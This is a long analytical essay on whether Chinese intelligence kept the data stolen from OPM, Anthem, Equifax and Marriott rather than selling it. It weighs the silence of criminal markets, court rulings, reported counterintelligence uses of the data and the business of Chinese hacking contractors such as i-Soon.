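The starting odds should also differ between the four breaches. Security-clearance files are an obvious target for spies, so an investigator might begin the OPM case with at least even odds that a state was responsible. From even odds, silence raises that probability to 75%, even if the data from 30% of criminal thefts never surfaces. A credit bureau's files are attractive to any fraudster, so the Equifax case should start with lower odds of a state, and the conclusion depends more on the silence.

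### Other explanations for the silence

Experts disagreed about what the missing Equifax data meant. According to the television station WTSP's summary of CNBC's report, some with law enforcement backgrounds thought criminals had the data and were waiting for a safer time to sell it. This "too hot" theory becomes less plausible every year.

A private sale could keep data out of sight for much longer. The best example is the 2013 theft from Yahoo, which affected more than a billion accounts. Andrew Komarov of the security firm InfoArmor attributed it to four Eastern European criminals, whom he called Group E. They had no presence on underground forums and never dealt directly with their customers, Threatpost reported. According to Business Standard, nobody knew what had happened to the data for three years, until the group quietly began offering it in August 2016. Three buyers, two of them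 known spammers, paid about $300,000 each. The third asked for the records of ten US and foreign officials to prove the data was real, which made Komarov suspect an intelligence agency, according to IBTimes UK.

Komarov also said that a client with links to a government had offered close to $1 million for exclusive access, and that Group E refused. The refusal made commercial sense because three non-exclusive sales brought in about $900,000 and the group could still sell more copies. A state that wants to be the only owner of a stolen database may therefore have to pay a great deal, and it cannot check that the seller has deleted the original.

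This account comes from one security firm, InfoArmor. Yahoo blamed a state for the theft and said it could not verify the firm's conclusions, although it accepted that a sample might match a file it had received from law enforcement. If Komarov is right, criminals kept one of the largest databases ever stolen out of public view for three years, which is longer than the published checks on Equifax's data lasted. But Komarov eventually found out about the sales, and each new buyer makes discovery more likely, so private sales are a better explanation for a few years of silence than for permanent silence.

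The records might also have been lost or destroyed. Bridis reported that in 2015 the US government was trying to find the OPM files on foreign servers so that it could delete, encrypt or corrupt them. It was unlikely to succeed, because some copies were probably offline. China says its police arrested criminals for the OPM theft. If so, the police presumably seized the criminals' computers. The Chinese state would then have the files without having ordered the theft, and nobody would see them on a market.

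Finally, a criminal might have sold the data, or a way into the network, to a government. Silence alone doesn't show whether this happened or the government's own hackers stole the data. The difference matters because a criminal who sells to a state may keep a copy.

### Why OPM cannot test the argument and Equifax can

Officials blamed China for the OPM breach partly because the stolen data had not surfaced, so using OPM as evidence that data stolen by China doesn't surface would be circular. If the files had appeared on a criminal forum in May 2015, investigators might well have blamed criminals, and OPM would not now be counted among China's thefts.

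This kind of selection can make databases stolen by China seem to surface much less often than they do. Suppose Chinese intelligence stole ten databases and three later appeared for sale. If analysts blamed criminals for those three, the list of known Chinese thefts would contain only the seven that never surfaced. The true rate of silence would be 70%, but the rate calculated from the list would be 100%.

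The circularity is only partial in OPM's case, because the shared malware and the classified intelligence also linked the theft to China. Even so, the 90% in the Bayesian example, the share of state thefts in which the data never surfaces, has to come from cases where investigators identified the thief without relying on the silence. The four breaches are also not four independent pieces of evidence. The same hackers probably carried out the OPM and Anthem thefts, so a single decision to keep the data could explain the silence in both.

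Equifax is a better test. In February 2019, before anyone was publicly charged, CNBC's sources with an intelligence background inferred that a foreign state had the data, partly because it had not surfaced. A year later, a grand jury charged four members of the PLA. The charges give the inference some independent support, because they concern what the men did inside Equifax's network, which prosecutors could not prove by pointing to a lack of sales.

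If the charges are true, the experts were right that a state had the records but probably wrong about how it got them. According to Gizmodo Australia, the investigators with intelligence experience had agreed that a criminal probably stole the data and that someone acting for a foreign state then bought it. The U.S. Department of Justice says the four soldiers broke in and took the data themselves, and its announcement does not mention a criminal who found the way in or sold the data. The experts had also left open whether the state was Russia or China.

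Equifax is one success for the inference, but the people who made it deserve limited credit because they had clues besides the silence. One source was a former senior intelligence official with direct knowledge of the investigation, and Bloomberg had reported in 2017 that the hackers' techniques resembled those of state-sponsored groups. The credit is also limited because other experts looked at the same silence and suspected criminals.

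### Can the same theft serve spies and fraudsters?

The argument from silence depends on the assumption that a spy service would keep its data away from criminals. American judges disagreed about this when federal employees sued OPM and KeyPoint, the contractor whose login the hackers had used. To bring a case in federal court, the employees had to show an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. Most relied on the risk of future identity theft, so the courts had to consider what the hackers were likely to do with the files.

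In an ordinary breach, judges can assume that thieves who take personal data intend to commit fraud with it. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the District Court in Washington refused to make that assumption about the OPM breach, pointing to widespread reports that China was responsible, and dismissed the claims (Jackson, 2017). Some of the 38 named plaintiffs had suffered fraud, but Jackson found no pattern in it. One had a false tax return filed in his name, and another found unauthorized charges from Best Buy. OPM's forms did not ask for active credit card numbers, so the card fraud probably had another source.

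Jackson also cited an estimate that about 3.3% of people suffer some form of identity theft in a given year. At that rate, roughly 700,000 of the 21.5 million people in the files would be victims every year even without the OPM breach. A few frauds among the plaintiffs are therefore weak evidence that the breach caused them, as was also true for Anthem's customers.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed the decision on this point in June 2019, by two judges to one. The majority in *In re* (2019) held that espionage and identity theft are "not mutually exclusive", so hackers working for a foreign government might also have wanted to commit fraud. It said Jackson should not have relied on her own "surmise" about China, since the complaints did not say who the hackers were. It also refused to treat a year or two without a clear pattern of fraud as proof that the victims were safe, given how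 patient the hackers had been.

In his dissent, Judge Stephen Williams gave the best argument for expecting silence from a spy service. He wrote that a foreign power that wanted leverage over the United States would be "most unlikely" to let its agents sell the data, because fraud would alert the victims and could ruin the intelligence operation for a comparatively trivial sum. He also thought that with so many victims, any pattern of fraud should have been easy to see, so two years without one suggested that the data had not been stolen for fraud.

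The majority's ruling does not mean that criminals had the OPM data. At that early stage of a lawsuit, judges must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims and draw reasonable inferences in their favour, so the majority decided only that future identity theft was plausible enough for the case to continue. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, still criticised the majority for speculating about the hackers' intentions. But the comment overstated the majority's position when it said they had inferred that the hackers were not spying. The majority had accepted that an espionage motive was likely.

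The evidence favors Williams's view of the OPM breach. GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) found that by September 2018 about 3 million people had used OPM's identity-theft services, and that the included insurance had paid claims to approximately 61 people, at an average of $1,800. Claims are a crude measure, since the law already limits what consumers can lose to card fraud. But if criminals had used the files on a large scale, there would probably have been many more claims.

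Williams's argument explains why a spy service would want its hackers to leave the data alone, but its weakness is that the hackers may want something different. Yahoo's second major breach, in 2014, shows how this can happen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* describes an indictment of two hackers and two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already among the FBI's most wanted cybercriminals. Prosecutors say the officers used him to break into Yahoo instead of arresting him.

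Belan copied at least part of a database covering more than 500 million accounts. He and the officers used it to forge cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in, and entered at least 6,500 accounts without a password. Many belonged to people of obvious interest to the FSB, such as Russian journalists and US officials. Belan also made money for himself by searching users' emails for credit card and gift card numbers, stealing the contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic for commissions. According to the indictment, the officers gave him information about FSB investigations that would have helped him avoid being caught.

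Belan's case shows that a state can direct a theft without stopping its hacker from profiting from the same access, although the department did not accuse him of selling the database itself. Someone who saw only the spam and the stolen card numbers would have concluded that Yahoo's intruder was an ordinary criminal. State direction therefore doesn't guarantee silence, especially when the hacker is a career criminal. A soldier in a military research institute probably has fewer chances to make money on the side, but China's contractors have sometimes sold what they stole.

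### Would a sale have proved the opposite?

A government might also sell some of the data to make the thieves look like ordinary criminals, which intelligence officers call a false-flag operation. AP's sources feared Beijing might do this. A bank's security analyst similarly told CNBC that a state might sell the Equifax data "just to save face".

If states sometimes sell a sample of stolen data as a decoy, silence is a less reliable sign that a state was the thief. Suppose such sales reduce the share of state thefts that stay silent to 70%. In the earlier example, where 30% of criminal thefts stay silent, the probability that a state was the thief falls from 50% to about 44%.

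If investigators take silence as a sign of China and also dismiss any sale as a Chinese trick, no result could count against China, and the search would be worthless as evidence. To avoid this, they would have to decide in advance what a real criminal sale would look like. A large sale, with many buyers and a wave of fraud, would do China a lot of harm as a decoy, because it would warn the people China wanted to target and give American investigators samples to study. China could stage a small sale with little harm to itself, so a small sale would be weak evidence of who the thief was.

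In December 2015, Xinhua announced that criminals had carried out the OPM breach. China could have made that story much easier to believe by posting a few thousand genuine records on a forum as a decoy, but nobody has confirmed finding any.

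## What has China done with the records?

Signs that Chinese intelligence was using the records would be much better evidence than the absence of a sale. American officials, most of them speaking anonymously, say they have seen such signs. But nobody has published a document showing that China identified a particular person from these databases, and the best-known cases began too early for the four thefts to explain them.

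### How cross-matching works

An intelligence service can look up the same person in several databases and check whether the entries agree. Suppose an American named Anna Reed arrives in an African capital to work on trade at the US embassy. A Chinese intelligence officer wonders whether she really works for the CIA. The officer has her full name, birth date and passport number from an airline's passenger list.

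The officer starts with the OPM files. OPM kept background checks on State Department staff, so a genuine diplomat should be in the files. Reed is not, and some intelligence agencies vet their own people. War on the Rocks' *The 9 Scariest Things That China Could Do* (2015) described this test soon after the breach. It added that the State Department stopped publishing its register of Foreign Service officers in 1974 because the register allowed the same comparison.

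A missing file proves little by itself. Suppose the embassy has 200 American staff, including 20 who work for the CIA and have no OPM file. Suppose 18 of the other 180 are also absent from the stolen files, because they joined recently, changed their names or had files that the hackers did not copy. Then 20 of the 38 people absent from the stolen files work for the CIA, so the probability that Reed is a CIA officer has risen from 10% to about 53%.

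The Starwood reservations that hackers took from Marriott could narrow the list further, because they contain what Fortune (2018) called "information on who is staying where". According to Reed's official biography, she had a desk job in Washington from 2012 to 2014, but in those years she made eleven short hotel stays in Vienna and Dubai. If 10 of the 20 CIA officers and 2 of the 18 others have unexplained stays like these, the probability that Reed is a CIA officer rises to 10 in 12, or 83%. The search would miss the other ten CIA officers, who stayed in other hotels. Flight records might catch some of them, but would add little about Reed, because someone who stayed in Vienna and Dubai probably flew there.

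Anthem's records include employers and incomes. If Anthem insured Reed in 2013 and her entry lists her employer as a consulting firm in Virginia, her biography is probably false. The Equifax file would mostly help confirm that these entries belong to one woman, because both it and Anthem's records include Social Security numbers. A full credit history might reveal more, such as a mortgage too large for a junior diplomat's salary, but the personal details that prosecutors listed in the Equifax case do not include loans or payments.

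China could use the 5.6 million fingerprints stolen from OPM to expose someone travelling under a false name, if that person had once given prints for an ordinary federal job and a border post took them again.

Once the officer suspects Reed, the records of her old trips become more valuable. The officer can search China's own travel records for Chinese officials who were in Vienna or Dubai on the same dates. One of them may be Reed's source.

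### Why the records are worth more if they stay secret

A stolen database stays useful to an intelligence service, however often the service searches it, as long as the people in it carry on as before. Chinese officers who have identified Reed can follow her to her next meeting, but if the CIA learns that they know who she is, it can bring her home and warn her sources.

The OPM theft has been public since June 2015, but some of what China gained from it is still secret. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that September that the agencies did not know exactly whose records the hackers had taken, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. Publishing the files would show them, and selling the files privately would risk the same, since a buyer might pass a copy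 to American investigators.

Meanwhile, the United States has to guess what China knows. *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, The Business Standard's reprint of the last part of a 2020 Foreign Policy series, cites three current and former senior officials who described an effort to reconstruct at least part of it. Analysts combine the data that China probably has with intelligence about whom its spies are interested in, then warn the likely targets. One official said it took "forever" to get the OPM data into a usable form.

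A government might also have reasons to publish such files. War on the Rocks suggested that China could release them through a front, or issue a list of supposed spies. In the late 1960s, East Germany's secret police sponsored a book called *Who's Who in the CIA*, which named about 3,000 people, most of whom did not work for the agency. A similar list drawn from OPM's files could have embarrassed Washington and endangered real officers. If China has the files, it has apparently chosen not to publish them.

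### Reported uses

The most detailed account of how China has used data to catch spies is a Foreign Policy series by the journalist Zach Dorfman, who interviewed over three dozen current and former US officials. The first part, *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, reports that American intelligence noticed around 2013 that China was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew to Africa and Europe for sensitive work. In some cases Chinese operatives began following them as soon as they cleared passport control. The surveillance was sometimes so obvious that the Americans thought China wanted them to notice, while at other times only technical countersurveillance detected it.

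The location mattered because the CIA was using China's growing presence abroad to meet and recruit Chinese officials it could not safely approach in Beijing. Three former officials described the exposures. CIA officials inferred from them that China had probably combined stolen travel, health and personnel data to find the officers, but they had no conclusive proof. The article does not give the number of officers China identified.

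Two former CIA officials told Foreign Policy that by about 2010 the Chinese security services had a sophisticated travel-intelligence programme, with databases of flights and passenger lists. Former officials also said that Chinese intelligence had hacked biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, from Bangkok's international airport. A former senior official of the National Security Agency said that around this time China went from merely stealing large datasets to searching them quickly. These claims support the idea that China could use the four databases once it had them.

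Other reports concern recruitment. In 2012, according to a former counterintelligence executive, Chinese and Russian operatives abroad approached the spouses of a few US officials whose sensitive jobs should have been hard to discover. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to entrap an official's wife accompanying her children on a school trip to China. The former executive found the timing suspicious because foreign services usually work out who is of interest towards the end of a visit, but these approaches began at the airport. American officials also wondered whether OPM's files explained an increase in attempts to recruit Chinese American translators visiting family in China.

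*China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015), a Los Angeles Times story from August 2015, is the report that best fits the four thefts. It reported that US intelligence officials had seen evidence that the MSS had combined Anthem's data, OPM's clearance files and passenger records stolen from United Airlines. Two officials said this kind of analysis had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives.

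William Evanina, the government's top counterintelligence official, gave the only confirmation from a named source. When the reporters asked whether adversaries had used the information against US operatives, he answered "Absolutely". His answer carries considerable weight because he had access to the classified evidence. But the story covered Russia as well as China, and it is unclear from the published answer which country he meant, which database it used or whom it harmed.

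It is also unclear what happened to the engineers and scientists. Bennett told PBS News Hour that they had ordinary jobs and occasionally helped the intelligence agencies, which worried about them more than about trained spies. Asked what "compromised" meant, he said intelligence officials had evidence China was using the data but "we don't know exactly how". Government staff were warned, for example, to be careful of strangers at airports who seemed to have a lot in common with them. So the network's exposure may mean only that China could now recognise its members. The story also mislabels the Anthem data as medical.

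China's embassy replied that its government "firmly opposes and combats all forms of cyberattacks", according to The Washington Times (2015).

Published the day the story appeared, emptywheel's *Did China and Russia Really Need Our Help Targeting Spook Techies?* (2015) offered another explanation for how the engineers and scientists were exposed. It pointed to John Reidy, a CIA contractor who had complained about a failure in the agency's own systems. In a heavily redacted appeal, Reidy said he had warned by 2007 that adversaries had compromised several operations, and he put the share at "upwards of 70%" by 2010. emptywheel inferred from the unredacted parts that hackers had broken into a reporting system built by contractors. If so, foreign spies might have found the engineers and scientists years before anyone copied OPM's files, but nobody has shown that Reidy's case involved the same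 people.

China may also have shared the stolen files widely inside the country. Current and former officials told Foreign Policy that Chinese intelligence orders private technology companies to "condition" large stolen datasets, including OPM's, by cleaning and organising them for analysis. The officials mentioned Alibaba and Baidu as companies with the necessary skills, and neither answered requests for comment. A former counterintelligence executive said some company employees resented the extra work. If this is right, many people outside the intelligence services have handled the data, and any of them might have copied it. That would make the lack of a public leak more impressive than if a single ministry had kept the files on its own computers.

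### The first cases came before the thefts

The exposures in Africa and Europe are the most quoted evidence that China used the stolen records, but their dates are a serious problem.

| Date | Reported event | Databases that the hackers had by then copied, on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | China tracks flights and passenger lists | None of the four |
| 2010 to about 2012 | China destroys the CIA's network of sources in the country | None of the four |
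| 2012 | Approaches to officials' spouses | None of the four |
| From about 2013 | China identifies CIA officers in Africa and Europe | None of the four |
| By August 2015 | Compromise of the technical support network | OPM and Anthem |

The earliest known theft of records in the four breaches was in July 2014, so these breaches cannot explain how China recognised a CIA officer at an airport in 2013.

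An earlier theft from OPM might explain the approaches to spouses in 2012. Foreign Policy described them as coming after the OPM breach, and a former official told the magazine that American intelligence knew of an initial hack that year. OPM's logs were poor, so nobody can rule out that the intruder of July 2012 copied personnel files. But there is no public evidence of this, and "the OPM breach" in these accounts may refer to several years of intrusions.

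China could also have identified CIA officers without the OPM files. It had its own travel databases and the airport data. It had also exploited a flaw in the online system the CIA used to communicate with its sources, and between 2010 and about 2012 it imprisoned or killed dozens of them. Some of those sources could have described the officers they had met. The first exposures in Africa and Europe probably came from some mixture of this information.

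Cases after 2014 could still have depended on the four databases, but Foreign Policy did not date the later exposures precisely enough to separate them from the first ones. The 2013 cases are therefore good evidence that China wanted this kind of data and knew how to use it, but not that it used these particular records. The Los Angeles Times report is much better evidence of that use, because it names two of the databases and was published after both thefts. It still relies on anonymous officials for everything except Evanina's one-word answer.

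In December 2018, some US intelligence officials believed that the Marriott hackers wanted to add to the data China had already taken from OPM and health insurers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. investigators point to China in the Marriott data hack* (2018). No published case involves a person China found through a Starwood reservation.

### How much damage did the thefts do?

Some experts doubted from the start that the OPM theft would be a disaster for American spies. In *The OPM Hack*, a 2015 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake argued that the damage was manageable because the United States knew about the theft. If the theft had gone unnoticed, the Americans might have needed years to work out why Chinese intelligence suddenly knew so much. Knake also thought the CIA should have prepared long ago for the missing-file test, which commentators on Twitter had worked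 out within a week. He noted that the test could not expose officers under non-official cover, who pose as businesspeople or other private citizens, because nobody expects them to have a government personnel file.

This last point is right about OPM but weaker for the combined databases. Hotel stays and an employer's name could raise suspicions about a supposed businesswoman as easily as about a supposed diplomat. Knake also accepted that, under his remedy, many CIA officers might have to spend the rest of their careers at a desk. An agency that withdraws an officer because China might recognise her loses her work abroad, even if nobody in Beijing ever looked her up.

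Knake was more convincing on blackmail. He knew of only one case since the Second World War in which blackmail helped make a US government employee give up secrets. It involved Clayton Lonetree, a Marine at the embassy in Moscow whom a Soviet agent had seduced. Employees who admitted past drug use on an SF-86 and still received a clearance also have little to fear from a threat to tell the government. But spies do not need blackmail to recruit people. Knake pointed out that Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging traitors in American history, spied for money, and the SF-86 asks about finances.

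Other sceptics trusted in tradecraft, the methods officers use to avoid surveillance and meet sources safely. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, told Foreign Policy that officers expect good tradecraft, rather than a false job title, to protect their operations. He saw the OPM breach as confirming threats they already knew about. Good tradecraft limits the harm if China identifies an officer, but China still has reason to try. Gail Helt, a former CIA analyst who worked on China, remembered the breach as "absolutely terrifying", partly because of what it might mean for people the agency had recruited.

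The most public dispute was over whether the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing. In September 2015, current and former officials told the Washington Post that it had withdrawn a number of them as a precaution. The officials feared that China would compare OPM's files with the list of embassy staff, as in the example of Reed. CNN (2015) reported a further worry that China could check OPM's data against visa applications to spot future intelligence employees. But in November, Clapper flatly denied that the United States had removed the officers, according to The Hill's *Intelligence head*.

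Clapper spoke on the record and was in a position to know, so his denial probably deserves more weight than the anonymous claim, though he also had an obvious reason not to confirm to China that its theft had worked. Even if there was a withdrawal, it would show only that American officials feared a match, not that China had made one. Weeks before his denial, Clapper had told senators that the stolen files were "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years", so he did not think the theft was harmless.

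For Equifax, the official evidence points the other way. When prosecutors announced the charges, more than two years after the theft, a reporter asked Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, whether China might use the data to target American officials. He said that it could help to build "targeting packages", or files on people whom spies want to approach, but "we have not yet seen that in this case", according to Rev's *Transcript* (2020). The FBI would not see every use, and China could still use the data later. But Bowdich was announcing charges against Chinese soldiers, so he had good reason to mention an example if he could.

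On the same day, Evanina called the theft "a counterintelligence attack on the nation", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2020). He worried most that China would use the data to find people at universities and research firms who had access to useful information. That is plausible, but he was describing what China could do with the data rather than what it had done.

### Could the records help China build AI?

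Three years after Barr linked the stolen data to Chinese AI, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, went further. He told an audience at Davos that China's AI ambitions were "built on top of massive troves" of stolen intellectual property and sensitive data, Fortune (2023) reported. Neither man named an AI system trained on these records.

The claim can mean two different things. One is that developers use the records to train a model. Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers would be almost useless for training a chatbot. The records might be more useful for a narrower system, such as one that decides whether two slightly different entries describe the same person, or one that predicts from someone's debts and foreign contacts whether an approach to them might succeed. OPM's interview notes would suit the predictive system well. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone in China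 has built either system from the stolen files.

The other meaning is that China uses AI to search the records, and there is a little evidence for this. The thieves had probably collected more than human analysts could ever examine, according to a late 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Journal that people had at first wondered whether anyone could use AI to combine such datasets and pick targets from them. In the previous two years, he said, "we've seen evidence that that, in fact, has happened".

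Smith made the claim on the record, and Microsoft can see a lot of hacking against its customers. His example was a China-linked attack in 2021 on tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft's email software, in which the company saw signs of "very specific targeting". But hackers can also choose their targets carefully using public websites or previously stolen emails. Smith did not explain how Microsoft knew that these hackers had used the older databases, or which ones they had used.

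### What has emerged since 2025?

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 that links a person's exposure or recruitment to any of the four databases. The recent evidence mostly concerns new thefts. In August 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warned with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were keeping long-term access to networks around the world. Their activity partly overlapped with that of a group known as Salt Typhoon. *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, a notice about the same campaign from New Zealand's NCSC, warned that data from telephone companies, hotels and transport firms could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements. This is the same kind of matching as in Reed's case, with newer data, but the notice describes a capability and does not identify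 any victims.

More intrusions followed in late 2026. In November, the CIA and at least two other spy agencies found a breach that had exposed some of their unclassified information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it. In early December, officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If those suspicions are right, China is still collecting data on American intelligence staff, perhaps partly because its older records are going out of date.

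Chinese spies can also find people without stealing anything. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites, according to AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026). Many people list their employer, skills and sometimes their security clearance on these sites. When a Chinese recruiter approaches an American official, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the recruiter found the name in OPM's files or a public profile.

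Some of the stolen data has also become less useful. The missing-file test worked best in 2015, when almost every serving diplomat should have been in OPM's files. A diplomat who joined in 2020 is missing from the stolen files because they were taken years earlier, so the test can no longer distinguish new diplomats from new spies. Other parts of the data will stay useful much longer. Fingerprints do not change, family ties usually last, and some of the junior officials who filled in an SF-86 in 2014 will hold senior posts in the 2030s.

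## Do Chinese state hackers always keep what they steal?

Chinese intelligence has good reasons to keep the four databases secret, but a stolen file can get out against the wishes of the ministry that wanted it. The hacker can sell a copy, or an outsider or employee can take the file from an organisation that holds it. The government can also choose to give the data to a friendly country. American officials and private researchers have reported examples of all three, some on much better evidence than others. None is a confirmed leak of any of the four databases, although one may involve OPM's.

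### Who chooses the targets, and who pays?

China's ministries buy much of their hacking from contractors. According to Fortune (2025), these companies form a sprawling industry that steals data abroad to sell to the Chinese authorities. The best known is i-Soon, a Shanghai company that at times had more than 100 employees. In March 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Ministry of Public Security officers, all still at large, over hacking between about 2016 and 2023.

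The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS or MPS and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The bureaus were in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*. i-Soon could therefore offer the same stolen emails to several customers within one government, and each sale would create another custodian, meaning an organisation or person with a copy.

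According to Krebs on Security, leaked company chats show that clients sometimes gave i-Soon lists of organisations to hack. In one chat, an employee reports breaking into a university and then learning that it was not on the list. In other cases, i-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), a Washington Post report reprinted by The Day, gives two examples. In December 2021, the company said it had got into the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile, and it found an interested client 37 minutes later. When a state security bureau in southern China asked for material on Hong Kong, an employee suggested emails from Malaysia instead.

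The same report describes hundreds of deals with Chinese police, from small jobs at $1,400 to multi-year contracts worth up to $800,000. Customers often complained about the quality of what they bought. Many of the hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, so the lowest price for a single inbox was more than ten months' pay. That gave them an obvious motive to sell stolen data privately.

A stolen file may also pass through more than one company. Either i-Soon or Chengdu 404, a firm whose staff US prosecutors had charged with hacking in 2020, had probably worked as the other's subcontractor. i-Soon owed Chengdu 404 more than a million yuan (about $140,000).

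i-Soon mostly served the police ministry, according to an analyst quoted by PBS, and by its own account it concentrated on Asia, according to a report by BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. It is therefore an imperfect guide to whoever robbed OPM. But its business shows how a theft could happen in the way some US officials suspected in OPM's case, with contractors breaking in on their own initiative because they expected the MSS to want the files.

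### Sales to customers outside the government

The best evidence that state-linked hackers sell what they steal to other people is the case of Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, which prosecutors made public on the same day as the i-Soon charges. Yin was a hacker, and Zhou was a broker who owned most of a Shanghai security company that had employed Yin. Both men are still at large, and the charges are unproven.

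The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng* describes how the business worked between June 2018 and November 2020. The conspirators scanned American networks for weaknesses, installed hidden programs that let them return, and copied files to servers they controlled. Zhou discussed prices with clients and sold either the files or access to the networks, so customers could take what they wanted. Prosecutors listed 15 bitcoin payments for rented servers, worth only about $466 altogether. Some of the money for the group's servers came from an account that a former member of the PLA owned or controlled.

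The seven American victims included a defence company, a law firm, a county government, a university hospital system and a think tank. The conspirators also stole from several foreign ministries. The stolen data included documents on electromagnetic weapons and warship design, and material that Zhou believed was about an American attack helicopter.

When it announced the charges, the department said that only some of the people who got stolen data from the two men had links to the Chinese government or armed forces, The Record reported. This is a direct official statement that hackers who supplied the Chinese state also supplied others. The indictment refers to "interested customers" without identifying any, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other customers were companies, criminals or foreign spies, or which files they bought. *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals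 for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), the announcement by the US Navy's investigators, NCIS, mentions only customers with ties to the Chinese government.

Zhou also dealt in the kind of information that the four breaches exposed. In 2020 he seemed to be working from a list of wanted data, including telephone data, border crossings and information on public servants, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*. The Treasury thought the list had "almost certainly" come from Chinese intelligence. So a broker seeking bulk personal data for spies had other customers at the same time. Nobody has publicly accused him of selling that data to those customers, and the stolen goods that prosecutors describe are mostly documents and emails.

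Some evidence suggests that hackers sell data the state doesn't want. The Justice Department said that contractors stole so indiscriminately that the data was "often of no interest to the PRC government", and that they therefore sold it to others. OPM's clearance files, by contrast, were about as valuable to the state as stolen data can be. A contractor who sold them elsewhere would risk losing the MSS as a customer, and would probably risk prison too. That is a good reason to expect fewer sales of the most valuable data. But the contractor would still have a copy after selling the data to the MSS, and he might take the risk if another buyer offered enough and he expected the sale to stay secret.

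The timing of the case makes the silence about the four databases weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence kept them. According to the indictment, Zhou was selling stolen data or access by July 2019. The public learned of the charges in March 2025, more than five and a half years later, and the indictment does not mention any advertisement on a forum. If prosecutors are right, someone watching the criminal markets in the meantime could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Chinese intelligence had kept everything these hackers took.

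### Did Xi's anti-corruption campaign stop the side business?

Former US officials told Foreign Policy that hackers working under the MSS's protection used to commit cybercrime on the side and pass a share of the proceeds to their bosses at the ministry. The magazine reported that such arrangements became "increasingly untenable" after Xi Jinping began an anti-corruption campaign in late 2012. Hackers took the records in all four breaches after the campaign began. If the officials are right, anyone at the MSS tempted to sell a copy faced a greater risk of punishment than they would have a few years earlier.

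The campaign did not end the practice. In 2020 a grand jury charged two hackers with working with the MSS's department in Guangdong while attacking victims around the world for personal profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. Yin and Zhou were allegedly in business around the same time, and the Treasury says Zhou arranged another sale in early 2021, of documents from an American defence contractor.

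These cases cannot show whether moonlighting became rarer, because nobody knows how many hackers were doing it before 2012 or how many have gone undetected since. They may also involve a different kind of corruption from the one the former officials described, in which ministry staff took a share. The indictment of Yin and Zhou does not allege that. Xi's campaign could have frightened ministry officers while private brokers carried on much as before. In that case, the campaign would protect a file that MSS officers had stolen themselves much better than one they had bought from a contractor.

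### When hacking companies lose their own files

In February 2024 someone posted more than 570 of i-Soon's files on GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and years of staff chats. Two specialists told Krebs on Security that they suspected an insider. One pointed out that the leaker's account used an email address registered a month earlier, so somebody had planned the leak. The Day reported that other experts thought a rival company might have hacked i-Soon.

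One spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that i-Soon's hackers seemed to have breached. The stolen data included 95.2 gigabytes of immigration records from India, 3 terabytes of call logs from the South Korean telephone company LG U Plus, and a 459-gigabyte sample of road-mapping data from Taiwan. These bulk thefts are similar in kind to the four American breaches. But the leaked files described the databases without including them, so nobody could use the leak to look up a traveller in India's immigration records.

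The leaker may have had no use for the databases. Whoever posted the files complained about bad working conditions and said that i-Soon was duping its government clients, and contracts and chats were enough to support those claims. Three terabytes of call logs would also be much harder to copy and publish unnoticed than a few hundred documents. Or i-Soon may have guarded the stolen data better than its paperwork. If either of the first two explanations is right, the databases' absence from the leak is weak evidence that i-Soon secured them well.

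Two more sets of company files appeared in May 2025 on DarkForums, an English-language forum for stolen data. SpyCloud's *State Secrets for Sale* examined both. The first seller offered documents from VenusTech, a large Chinese security company with many government clients, to the highest bidder. The advertisement's 16 screenshots included a spreadsheet that seems to show VenusTech had access to the email server of South Korea's National Assembly and sold an unnamed customer four batches of data from the server a month, for 65,000 yuan (about $9,000). A company with such a contract has to maintain its access, and may well keep copies of what it delivers. Again, the screenshots showed VenusTech's terms but none of the stolen emails.

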